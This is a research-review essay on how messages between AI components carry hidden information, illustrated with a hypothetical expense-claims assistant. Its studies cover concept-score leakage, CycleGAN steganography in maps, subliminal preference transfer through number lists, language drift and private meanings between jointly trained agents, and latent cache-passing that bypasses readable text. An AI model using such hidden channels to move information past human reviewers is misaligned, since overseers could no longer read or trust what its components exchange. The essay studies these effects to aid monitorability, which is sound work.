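Joint training with one concept gave an error of at most 0.50, in every case well below the error from using the true value of that concept. For one of the ten signs, the error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the true value, and almost as low as the joint model's error with all ten signs. The single score must have contained a good deal of information about the arthritis grade besides the sign it was named after. Separate training kept the errors close to those from the true concept.

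Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts themselves even without joint training, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one network to score handwritten digits on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained another to tell from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. They had removed all the fours and fives, so the true answer to both concepts was always no, and using those answers alone would give 50 per cent accuracy. The second network, using the scores, reached 69 per cent. Each score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so it also shows how the image compares with the others. That information helped the second network tell odd digits from even ones, although the first network had learned nothing about that distinction.

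In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained models to predict whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true. The bottleneck had scores for only two of the concepts. Given the true values of those two, the network they used can reach about 75 per cent accuracy. The jointly trained model exceeded 90 per cent because information about the third concept passed through the scores for the other two.

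*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation (here, the message) sufficient if it keeps all the information about the thing of interest, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Training a score to predict a concept pushes the score towards sufficiency, but nothing in that training makes it minimal.

These experiments use fairly small networks trained for one purpose. Most companies that build an assistant from a general language model don't train its parts jointly, so the pressure to fill spare capacity is weaker in their systems. The digit experiment is more worrying for these companies because its result didn't depend on that pressure on the sender.

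### Hidden detail in maps and number lists

Networks trained together can also learn to fill a channel with information while it still looks ordinary to a person. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, studied two networks trained on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One turned a photograph into a map and the other turned a map into a photograph. Training required the maps to look real and the round trip to return the original photograph. The visible content of a map isn't enough to meet the second requirement, since many photographs, with different roof colours and trees, correspond to the same map.

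The networks met this requirement anyway. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed that area as solid grey, but the second network restored the dots exactly. When Chu and colleagues increased the map's contrast, they found fine variation in areas that had looked blank. Nobody had asked the networks to hide a code in the map, but the training objective favoured one and the image had more than enough capacity to carry it.

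More recently, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that one language model could pass a preference to another through training data made up of lists of numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest, and then asked the student about its favourite animal. When the animal was the wolf and the student had its default opening instructions, the share of answers that named wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to as much as 50.4 per cent. The share reached 97.9 per cent when the instructions called the student ChatGPT in both training and testing.

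Each three-digit number can carry about ten bits, so even a short list can easily encode a preference among animals. In an earlier study cited by Nief and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to the points in the lists where teacher and student would have predicted different digits. When they excluded those points from training, the effect disappeared.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They trained the students with LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The size of the addition depends on a setting called the rank. The effect was strong only at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student seeing the same opening instructions in training and in the test. When they removed the default instructions for the test, the 50.4 per cent fell to 12.9 per cent.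 They conclude that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, but this conclusion may be too broad. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with OpenAI's models, which they trained through the company's own service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method that service uses.

This matters for the expense assistant if the company trains a new policy checker on the old planner's outputs. The outputs could pass other information to the checker even if a check shows that they contain only valid categories and amounts.

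### Measuring the leak

Since 2025, researchers have had better ways to measure leakage, the information that a message carries beyond its stated meaning. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what a concept's score reveals about the answer with what its true value reveals. For a score ĉ, a true value c and an answer y,

concepts-task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ;y) − I(c;y)] / H(y))

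H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer in bits, so the result is the extra information as a share of that uncertainty. The measure is the average of this share over the concepts. A second measure, interconcept leakage, does the same for what the scores reveal about one another.

High accuracy does not guarantee low leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both got every concept and every answer right. The researchers then replaced the scores with the true concept values, which should make no difference. One model was unaffected, but the other fell 67 percentage points short of a network trained on the true values because it had relied on other information in the scores. A radiologist who corrected a score in such a model could make the diagnosis worse. Across eight datasets, the concepts-task measure had correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 with this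 kind of failure, so it is informative but no substitute for the replacement test.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a possible example of such a leak, in which the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model classify the person as male. The leak doesn't make the model perform worse, so ordinary testing wouldn't reveal it.

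*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies both of Parisini and colleagues' measures to four designs. Concepts-task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.098 for a model that represents each concept as a vector, and 0.108 for a probabilistic design. Each score comes from a single training run, so the order of the two higher scores may not mean much. Parisini and colleagues also found leakage in vector-based models, and concluded that the extra information about the answer was the main reason for those models' high accuracy.

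The fourth design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but this does not count in its favor. It predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so it did not need the concepts to carry extra information. A leakage score describes one channel and is easy to misread when information can bypass that channel. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that several designs include such a bypass, and that closing it can substantially reduce accuracy.

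In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimated leakage in artificial data. They found that the stability of the result varied with the type of classifier they used, and that the number of dimensions in the features and the concepts strongly influenced the amount of leakage.

### Remedies and their cost

Training the components independently is the remedy whose effect on accuracy is clearest. It raised the error on the bird task from 19.9 to 24.0 per cent but barely raised it on the x-ray task. The first network's scores can still contain extra information, as the digit experiment showed, but the second network never learns to use it because it is trained only on true concept values. An outsider who reads the scores could still learn to use that information.

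Hard labels go further by replacing each score with a yes or no. Parisini and colleagues found leakage close to zero for models with hard labels and independent training. But hard labels can have serious drawbacks. Mahinpei and colleagues labeled images of digits by meaningless rules, each of which split the images into two groups at random, and tested whether networks could tell odd digits from even ones using only these labels.

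| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard labels, per cent | Accuracy with scores, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

The loss grows from about 3 percentage points to 14. Much of the lost accuracy never came from the concepts, so a designer who wants faithful explanations may not miss it. The middle column shows that a hundred hard labels, none related to odd and even, still gave 78 per cent. A set of labels can therefore reveal information that is not part of any single label's meaning, even when each label has exactly its stated meaning.

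Rounding is a milder version of the same remedy. A score with two decimal places has 101 possible values, or 6.7 bits, compared with about 30 bits for the 32-bit score. In the map experiment, Chu and colleagues found that noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 almost completely disrupted the hidden signal, as did ordinary JPEG compression, though a person looking at the map would lose nothing. However, they added the noise after training, and networks trained with it might have learned a coarser code that survived it.

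The expense assistant can round more safely because its designers know what the policy checker needs. Rounding the amount to whole currency units would reduce it from 16.6 bits to about 10. The designers could also replace the date with a yes or no for whether the claim is within the permitted period. That takes one bit and prevents the checker from working out which trade fair the employee attended, but the checker could then no longer apply a rule that depends on the day of the week.

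Removing fields reliably narrows a channel only if the components don't train together afterwards, or if the remaining fields are too small to carry the missing information. With true values, going from ten clinical signs to one raised the x-ray error from 0.16 to at least 0.59, because less information was available. With joint training, the error rose only from 0.42 to between 0.44 and 0.50, because the remaining score came to carry information that the missing ones had provided. Parisini and colleagues list an incomplete set of concepts among the main causes of leakage.

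Chu and colleagues suggested the opposite approach of adding an extra channel to the map, so that the leftover detail does not have to be hidden in the picture. Mahinpei and colleagues tried something similar by adding an unnamed score for the missing concept. That score did not consistently capture the concept, and the named scores still contained information about it.

Developers can also raise λ to give accurate concepts more weight in training. This reduces leakage, but Parisini and colleagues found that leakage levels off above zero, and that beyond a λ of about 10 the models often learned the task badly or leaked more. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a training penalty that directly targets information beyond the concept, to make messages minimal.

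Replacing the free-text note with a list of 32 standard reasons, such as "fewer guests than booked", would help the expense assistant more than any of these remedies. It would cut the note from 1,314 bits to 5, and the whole message to about 34. Claims that fit none of the reasons would go to a person. The company can estimate how many there would be before it changes anything, by counting how many of last year's notes the list would not have covered.

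## Whether messages keep their stated meaning

A narrow form limits how much information the planner can send the policy checker, but it doesn't determine what the planner's messages mean. In the company's list of sixteen expense categories, code 7 might stand for travel. Whether it keeps that meaning depends on how developers train the planner and the policy checker.

### Why a fixed format leaves the meaning open

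Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each based on the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. When components are trained separately, each has its own error. The planner's error is the mismatch between the category it chose and the one a person would have chosen, so every step pushes the planner towards using code 7 to mean travel.

In joint training, the error comes only from the final result. Let θ stand for the planner's weights, m for its message, z for the final result and ℓ for the error in z. The chain rule gives

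∂ℓ/∂θ = ∂ℓ/∂z · ∂z/∂m · ∂m/∂θ

The middle factor is the effect of the message on the result. The correct category isn't in the formula, so training favours any message that improves the result, whatever the designers wanted it to mean. A code or a word can't change by a tiny amount, so developers often train such messages with reinforcement learning, which also doesn't use the stated meaning and makes a message more likely if a good result followed it.

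If the planner starts to send code 7 for meals and code 3 for travel, and the policy checker swaps its reading of the two codes to match, every verdict stays the same, and so does the error. Sixteen codes can be assigned to sixteen categories in about 21 trillion ways, and the final error is the same for all of them as long as the checker's reading matches. Components that start with the right assignment gain nothing from a plain swap. But training doesn't correct them if they drift from that assignment, and it rewards a departure that reduces the error. The planner might learn to file a claim under "office supplies" whenever the checker would otherwise reach the wrong verdict.

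If the company only writes instructions for a general model, no gradient passes between the planner and the checker. Both components learned the word "travel" from ordinary text, which keeps its meaning stable. This protection weakens if the company later trains the planner on how smoothly claims go through, even if the checker stays fixed. An engineer who repeatedly rewrites both sets of instructions and keeps the pair with the best results is also selecting messages by their effect, though much more slowly.

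### Modules and their names

Some of the clearest evidence on joint training comes from systems that answer questions about pictures. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that builds a separate network for each question from small reusable networks called modules. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two modules locate the red shapes and the circles, a third shifts the marked area upwards from the circles, a fourth finds where that area overlaps the red shapes, and a fifth decides whether anything is left. The first four pass on maps marking where something is in the picture.

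The researchers trained all the modules together on the final answers, although this looks like a system of defined channels. They call the modules' names "a notational convenience". The "cat" module recognises cats only if training happens to push it that way, because nobody sets it up to do so.

The modular system scored 90.6 per cent on a set of 244 yes-or-no questions about 15,616 images of coloured shapes, compared with 65.3 per cent for an ordinary network and 63.0 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Andreas and colleagues looked at examples of the maps and concluded that joint training had given each module the right role. On photographs, the modules alone scored 42.7 per cent. The score rose to 54.8 per cent when the researchers added a second network that received the question but not the picture, so part of the system's success on photographs came from outside the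 modules.

*Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) measured whether modules do what their names suggest. Its system takes two photographs and a sentence, and judges whether the sentence is true of them. For "All the dogs are black", it should find the dogs, filter for the black ones, and check that the two counts match. In one example, the "find" module missed a dog because it had taken over part of the filter's work, but the system still gave the right answer.

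The researchers had experts mark the correct output of every module for 536 examples. They scored each module from 0 to 1 on how well its selections matched the experts' answers. The highest possible score was 0.89, because the system can choose only among areas that another program proposes. The researchers supplied the correct sequence of modules for each sentence, so errors in planning did not affect the results.

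| Network | Correct answers, per cent | Match between modules and their names |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7 | |
| Modules, with a counter that sees the image | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds up the earlier modules' scores | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Counter that also allows for overlapping areas | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" trained first on known answers | 69.6 | 0.36 |
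| The same, with each module also limited to its own words | 68.7 | 0.47 |

The most accurate modular network was also the one whose modules least matched their labels. Its counter received the image and could learn to find the dogs itself, so the network could count them correctly even if the "find" module did not find them. A counter that receives only the earlier modules' scores has to rely on them.

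The last row of the table applies the same idea to words. In the phrase "red car", a language model's vector for "car" also reflects the word "red". A module meant to find cars could therefore find only red cars, leaving nothing for the filter to remove. To prevent this, Subramanian and colleagues blanked out the other words before computing the vector. Restricting a component's input can thus help its messages keep their stated meaning, as well as limiting the information available to it.

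Even the best network averaged only about half of the possible score, and its scores varied widely by object. It scored 0.71 for finding dogs, which are common in the data, but 0.05 for safety pins. Anyone monitoring such a system would find its messages least reliable in unusual cases, which are often the important ones.

Subramanian and colleagues got a better result with questions about written passages. They measured how far each module's output deviated from the passages that people had marked. Training some of the modules directly on their intermediate outputs reduced the deviation from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score for answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. It also helped with unfamiliar questions, raising the score from 32.3 to 78.3 when the training questions asked for maximums and the test questions asked for minimums. With photographs, however, more faithful modules did not generalise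 better, and the least faithful network tended to do best, so developers can't assume that making messages readable will also improve performance.

The choice of modules also affects the deviation. Without modules for sorting and comparing, it was 8.4, against 6.5 for the best system that had them. If no module can pick the longest touchdown, "find touchdowns" has to return only the longest one. In a version trained without example programs, removing a module that answered directly from the passage cut the deviation from 9.5 to 6.9, but the answer score fell from 63.5 to 60.8.

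The expense assistant could develop the same fault if its designers gave the policy checker the receipt photograph for context and then trained the checker jointly with the planner. The checker could infer the type of expense from the photograph and ignore the category. The category could then lose its stated meaning, and the checker's verdicts would not reveal the change.

Later research moved toward joint training. *Visual question answering*, a survey, reports that researchers saw the separate program that arranged the modules as a limitation. *Visual question answering* (2025) describes successors that used reinforcement learning to train the whole system end to end.

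### When trained agents drift away from English

Words have meanings before training starts, so they might seem more likely than a map or a code to keep their stated meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) tested this with two translation networks, one that turned French into English and another that turned that English into German. The researchers trained each network separately and then trained them together, rewarding the first for any message that helped the second produce the correct German, whether or not the message remained English.

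The table gives their results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches one by a person.

| Training | English message | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training only | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Further training for the second network only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Joint training | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Joint training, with a reward for fluent English | 23.60 | 27.67 |
| The same, with a reward for matching a picture | 24.75 | 28.08 |
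| One network from French to German, with no English | | 30.73 |

Joint training raised the German score by about 8 points and lowered the English score by nearly 15. For a sentence about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, one message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The second network still produced a sensible German sentence about an older man in black. In one run, "punk" came to mean "child". It appeared in 15 of the 35 messages that should have contained "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

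About three-quarters of the improvement in German required no drift. Training the second network alone raised the score from 16.30 to 22.37, and letting the first network change as well added only about 2 points. A company that wants its components to work better together could get much of the benefit by training only the component that receives the messages.

The reward for fluent English came from a language model that scored how plausible each message was as English. A fluent message can still have the wrong meaning, and Lee and colleagues give the example of a good sentence about democracy sent in place of "2 elephants and 1 lion". They therefore added a second model that scored how well the message matched a photograph of the scene. With both rewards, the networks kept most of their English and produced better German than with joint training alone. This is encouraging, but the second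 reward requires an independent check on what each message ought to mean. A photograph provides that check for translated captions, but there may be nothing comparable for a planner's note about why a claim deserves approval.

### True sentences with a private meaning

Drift can also occur when every message is correct English. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, studied a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same two pictures. The speaker describes one and the listener has to pick it out, so a guess would be right half the time. The researchers trained speakers together with a listener and then had people take the listener's place.

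| Speaker | Success with its own listener, per cent | Success with people, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the game | 98 | 50 |
| Trained only to write captions | 77 | 78 |
| Caption writer, then trained on the game | 82 | 62 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from its original language | 79 | 69 |
| Fixed caption writer, with a trained model choosing among its captions | 83 | 86 |

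The first speaker developed a code that was useless to anyone else. The last speaker did much better because training on the game did not change the part that wrote the sentences. The game could only train a separate part to choose among twenty captions that the fixed part had written.

Lazaridou and colleagues then ruled out bad English by having a speaker choose among captions that people had written about the picture. When training was limited to this choice, the speaker's own listener succeeded 88 per cent of the time and people succeeded 92 per cent of the time. When joint training could also change how both networks processed pictures, the listener's success rose to 96 per cent and people's fell to 88 per cent. Chance could explain some of the modest fall among people, but the listener went from 4 percentage points behind them to 8 ahead.

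In one game, the speaker chose "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess which one was meant, but the listener picked the right one. The sentence had taken on an extra meaning for the two networks, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift, to distinguish it from ungrammatical messages (structural drift) and messages that don't fit the picture (semantic drift).

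Restricting the speaker to true sentences wasn't enough because the choice of sentence still has the capacity to carry information. A choice among five captions can carry up to 2.3 bits, and the listener needs only one bit to tell two pictures apart. A person who checks the message against the picture will find nothing wrong with it.

Freezing the listener only partly prevents drift. The researchers retrained several speakers with a fixed listener that had learned from human captions. People's success rate rose from 69 to 75 per cent with the caption writer that had the penalty, but fell from 71 to 68 per cent with a speaker that learned captioning and the game together. One of the better speakers reached 93 per cent with the fixed listener and 86 per cent with people. A sender can adapt to the quirks of a receiver that never changes, so a company that trains its planner against a fixed policy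 checker should still expect some drift.

The company could easily apply this experiment's substitution test to the expense assistant by giving a sample of the planner's forms, along with the written rules, to a person in accounts or a model from another supplier. If the assistant's own checker reaches the right verdict much more often than the substitute, the forms may contain something that is not in the rules. The company would also need to test the substitute on forms that people had filled in, because the substitute might just be worse at checking forms.

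The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) calls language drift the main challenge in combining natural language with agents that learn by interacting. Researchers have since tried continuing ordinary language training alongside the cooperative task. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) reviews several such methods, including the one in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020).

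More recent work with reinforcement-learning agents suggests that direct teaching can keep the meanings of a small vocabulary stable. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents that hunt prey as a team learn a language people defined in advance. The researchers put trained agents in an empty setting and inserted messages by hand. When the message was that prey lay to the north, the agents became more likely to go north. The response to "west" was less clear because the agents already tended to go west. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) reports that agents taught human descriptions of what they observe also work better with new partners than agents left to invent a code.

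None of these agents is a large language model, and the networks that Lee and Lazaridou trained were tiny by current standards. A large model knows English much better, which might slow the drift, but it can also discover subtler codes. The older experiments establish that the pressure exists, but they provide little evidence of how quickly it would affect two modern models trained together.

### Passing internal states instead of words

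Developers can also deliberately abandon readable messages. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that natural language is a poor interface between models because turning a model's internal state into a sentence loses information. Writing is also slow, since a language model produces text one token at a time.

Two systems from 2025 pass on a model's cache instead of written text. For every token a language model reads or writes, each of its layers stores two sets of numbers in this cache, called keys and values. The model uses them to produce the next token without processing the whole text again, so the cache is in effect its working memory of the text so far.

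*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) connects two language models that may differ in family and size. Both models process the question. A small network, the fuser, then converts the first model's cache into a form the second can use and adds it to the second model's cache. A learned switch for each layer controls whether the addition is applied. Training adjusts only the fuser to improve the second model's answers, and both language models stay frozen.

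Fu and colleagues report that using the cache gives accuracy about 3.1 to 5.4 per cent higher than having the first model write its analysis out as text, and that answers arrive 2.5 times as fast on average. In their timings for one pair of very small models, the time was saved by not writing the text. An answer took 445 milliseconds with the cache and 1,596 with text, of which the first model spent 1,312 writing about 80 tokens.

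*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, which needs no training. A language model normally turns its last internal vector into a word and reads that word back in. In LatentMAS, the model instead feeds the vector back to itself, after a simple conversion, for up to 80 steps. The next agent then receives the caches from all of the model's layers, and only the last agent writes text.

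Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS had accuracy up to 14.6 per cent higher than teams that communicate in text, used 70.8 to 83.7 per cent fewer output tokens, and answered 4 to 4.3 times as fast. On an easy set of science questions, with four agents working in sequence, LatentMAS scored 2.2 points above the text-based team with the smallest of three models, 0.3 below it with the middle one and 0.4 above it with the largest. The token saving was smaller when LatentMAS was compared with a single model working alone. With the smallest model, the text-based team used 2,420 tokens, the single model 724 and LatentMAS 581. The single model scored 95.4 per cent and LatentMAS 98.6.

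Speed improves more consistently than accuracy and is probably the stronger commercial reason to give up text. Both teams used fairly small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, so their results do not show how much the largest models would gain.

A cache is also much harder to restrict than a message. LatentMAS passes on a cache that covers both the agent's original input and its reasoning. If the expense assistant worked this way, a planner that had read the employee's calendar would pass the policy checker its internal record of every entry, including the clinic appointment. The source labels would show this correctly, but the designers could no longer fix the problem by removing a field.

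Deleting part of a cache may not help either. In a preliminary experiment, Fu and colleagues had a model read worked examples followed by a question, then deleted the part of the cache that belonged to the examples. The model answered 62.34 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 58.42 per cent when it had never seen the examples and 63.39 per cent when their part of the cache was kept. Almost four-fifths of the benefit remained after the deletion because the numbers stored for the question already contained information from the examples. Deleting the calendar entries from the planner's cache could likewise leave much of their information behind.

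### Whether readable messages cost too much

Drexler and his critics disagreed about this drawback before any of these cache systems existed. Shah expected end-to-end systems to replace structured ones task by task.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) argued that powerful components are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. He objected to the requirement that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how it communicates, not to modules themselves. He expected this requirement to be "very uncompetitive" because people don't know enough about how the best cognitive structures work. Without it, he added, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and that label would not improve safety.

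He also doubted that many tasks divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service could hold that understanding and another write the essay.

In his later writing on role architectures, Drexler answers by separating how developers build a model from how they use it. He argues that the success of simple, general designs in machine learning is a fact about training models, and that it doesn't imply a complex job needs only one prompt and no division of work. A general model can even help design the roles it fills. Drexler also accepts unreadable exchanges during the development of proposals, which gives up part of the position Ngo attacked.

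The experiments support Shah on the direction of the effect, but the differences were small. A single network translating French directly into German beat every version that went through English, though the best pair of networks communicating in English came within 3 BLEU points of it. The photograph system without modules scored slightly higher than any version with them, and the most faithful modular network was 3 percentage points behind it. On the coloured shapes, the modular design did much better. That fits Shah's expectation that structured systems would do well first, though it also shows that structure can help when a task has separable steps.

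Ngo's distinction between modules and their interfaces has held up well. LatentMAS keeps the modules but discards the readable interface. One version divides the work among a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, the kind of orderly division of labour Drexler favours, yet three of the four produce no text. "Very uncompetitive" still seems too strong for the accuracy gains so far. It is closer to the truth for speed, at least where getting an answer four times as fast is worth a lot of money. None of the experiments measured safety, so they don't address the half of Ngo's dilemma about making powerful components safe.

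The same design supports Drexler's claim that general models can work within a structured workflow. It also shows that the structure doesn't ensure readable messages, because agents can keep their roles without exchanging text. His fallback of readable plans is more realistic, and it suits a system in which only the last agent writes text. But he relies on other components having to interpret a plan as actions, which doesn't guarantee that people will interpret it the same way. If the component that writes the plans and the one that carries them out have trained together, an instruction can be clear, true and approved by a reviewer, and still mean something extra to the component that receives it, as "Mike has a hat" did.

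Readable plans therefore offer the most protection when the component that carries them out was trained separately from the planner or not trained. The expense assistant's currency converter is ordinary software, so it will treat "EUR" as euros however developers train the planner. A planner that used "EUR" to mean anything else would get the wrong amount back. The policy checker helps keep the meaning of messages fixed in a similar way, but only as long as the company trains it separately from the planner.

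## Supplying a capability from outside so that its use is visible

The currency converter can ensure that "EUR" keeps its ordinary meaning only if the planner calls it. In section 9.5 of his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler expects a system to rely on such an efficient outside resource if training penalizes the system for building the same capability internally.

As Drexler points out, this penalty need not match the actual price of computing. Developers can set it higher to shape the system, for example by penalising a network's size during training even when memory is cheap.

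For a planner that could either call the converter or learn to convert currencies itself, training favours the call when

error with calls + price of calls < error without calls + price of internal capacity

This gives three conditions for the planner to rely on the converter. The planner must have access to the converter during training, because otherwise it can't call it and learns to manage alone. Using internal capacity must carry a penalty, because without one the planner loses nothing by memorising exchange rates as well. The converter must also be reliably better than the planner's own attempts, because if it fails on one claim in ten, the planner benefits from keeping a backup. The total penalty for calls also rises with use, so a system gains most by internalising the capabilities it needs most often.

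### Training a network to call an existing function

In *Neural Network Gradient-Based Learning of Black-Box Function Interfaces*, Jacovi, Hadash and colleagues (2019) trained networks to use ordinary software functions. Gradients can't pass through such a function, and only the final answers were labelled, not the correct inputs to the function. Their method for dealing with both problems is called Estimate and Replace.

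1. One network, the extractor, reads the question and produces inputs for the function.
2. A second network, the estimator, learns to imitate the function from examples of the real function's inputs and outputs.
3. During training, the extractor sends its inputs to the estimator. The error in the answer gives a gradient, which passes back through the estimator and adjusts the extractor.
4. After training, the researchers remove the estimator and connect the extractor to the real function.

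In one experiment, the function was a table that gave an answer digit for every combination of two, three or four digits, and the extractor received only pictures of handwritten digits. After training, the researchers replaced the table with a new random one. The estimator, which had learned the old table, was right 10 or 11 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. When they connected the new table in place of the estimator, accuracy was 95 to 97 per cent without retraining. This is good evidence that the table's contents were outside the extractor.

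The extractor also identified about 99 per cent of the digits correctly, although it was trained without digit labels. Two components trained together can swap the meanings of their codes, but here the estimator had to match a fixed function, so an extractor that reported threes as sevens would have looked up the wrong entries.

The outside function helped most when data were scarce. On questions such as "is 7.5 greater than 8.2?", the method reached 96.6 per cent accuracy from 250 training examples, while a network of the same design trained only on the answers reached 53.3 per cent. With 10,000 examples, the scores were 100 and 98 per cent. On harder questions about tables of data, accuracy was 17 per cent when the researchers trained the estimator in advance and then froze it, and 98 per cent when they kept training it alongside the extractor.

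Jacovi and colleagues argue that the requests help explain a prediction. In their example, a language model can query WordNet, a database of word relations, for synonyms and antonyms, and the words it looks up give some insight into how it reached its answer. They did not test this, and it seems to hold better for the digit table than for WordNet. The table's output is the answer, so the request fully accounts for it, but a model that receives synonyms as extra information can produce its answer without using them.

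The experiments also leave mostly untested Drexler's prediction about what a network will do when it could learn the work itself, because the finished system could answer only through the function. Jacovi and colleagues also limited the method to tasks that need a single function.

### Looking facts up instead of memorising them

A language model that can look up facts in a database could also memorise them instead. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, changed training so that memorising brings little benefit. They later renamed the models "limited memory" language models, which describes them better.

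The researchers had GPT-4o mark the specific facts in 1,000 documents, such as Napoleon's date of birth. They used the results to train a smaller model, which marked up a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. They stored each fact in a database as an entity, a relation and a value (Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769), for a total of 54.6 million entries. They also inserted a lookup into the text wherever a fact appeared.

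An ordinary language model learns by predicting every token from the ones before it. Zhao and colleagues left the values returned by the database out of the training error:

error = − Σ log p(token | earlier tokens), summed over all tokens except returned values

The model therefore learns to write the query and use the returned value, but training doesn't reward it for predicting that value. Drexler's argument relies on penalizing the use of internal capacity, whereas this method removes most of the benefit of using that capacity to store facts.

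The table gives results for the largest model trained for the paper, with 382 million parameters, and for Llama 2, an ordinary model about eighteen times its size. The first test measures how many facts in a generated biography are supported by a trusted source. In the second, the model must fill in the missing fact in short statements.

| Model | Supported facts in biographies, per cent | Statements completed correctly, per cent |
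|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Limited-memory training | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| The same, with the database switched off | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 |

The limited-memory models did about as well as ordinary ones on general language tasks, so moving facts out did no obvious harm to those abilities. Zhao and colleagues take the large drop without the database as a sign that the facts are outside the model. But without its database, the model still scored almost as well as an ordinary model on biographies and about three-quarters as well on statements. Some of those completions are probably guesses from context, and models this small store little about most people anyway, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

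They tested deletion on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. To make the model forget 5 per cent of this material, they deleted the entries from the database and did no further training. The model's answers then showed no statistically significant difference from those of a model that had never seen the deleted facts. The model with the deleted entries still answered questions about the other authors and lost none of its general ability. NPO, a leading method that removes facts by retraining, caused some loss of general ability.

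Deletion is easiest to show with invented authors, because their details appear nowhere else. A real person's birthplace may also appear in a sentence that the marking model missed, or be inferred from another entry. The database also accepts approximate matches, so a query for a deleted entry could return a similar one. Zhao and colleagues point out that such errors are easy to trace, because the query and the returned value can both be read.

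O'Brien and colleagues' filtering removed documents from the training data. A limited-memory model is trained on all the documents, but its training does less to make it memorize the marked facts. With either method, developers have to act before or during the main training.

### Models that can already do the work

Most companies start with a finished general model and then give it tools. By then the model has already learned arithmetic and many facts, so leaving them out would save nothing. The model might not use a tool for something it can do unaided.

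Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measured this with 4,000 arithmetic questions and a calculator. Four small open models first answered every question ten times without the calculator. If all ten of a model's answers to a question were right, the researchers counted the calculator as unnecessary for that model on that question. They then made the calculator available and recorded whether the model called it. The figures are percentages of all the questions.

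| Model | Calculator unnecessary, no call | Calculator unnecessary, called | Calculator needed, called | Calculator needed, no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4 | 38.2 | 11.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.1 | 12.0 | 6.3 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.1 | 8.4 | 10.5 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.9 | 15.0 | 13.2 | 39.0 |

Cheng and colleagues count the second and fourth columns of figures as mistakes. The first column is also a problem for someone trying to follow the system from outside, because that arithmetic leaves no record of a call. Together, the two columns without calls to the calculator make up between 51 and 82 per cent of the models' arithmetic. A call also does not show that the model lacked the ability, since 78 per cent of Qwen3-8B's calls were for sums it could do reliably.

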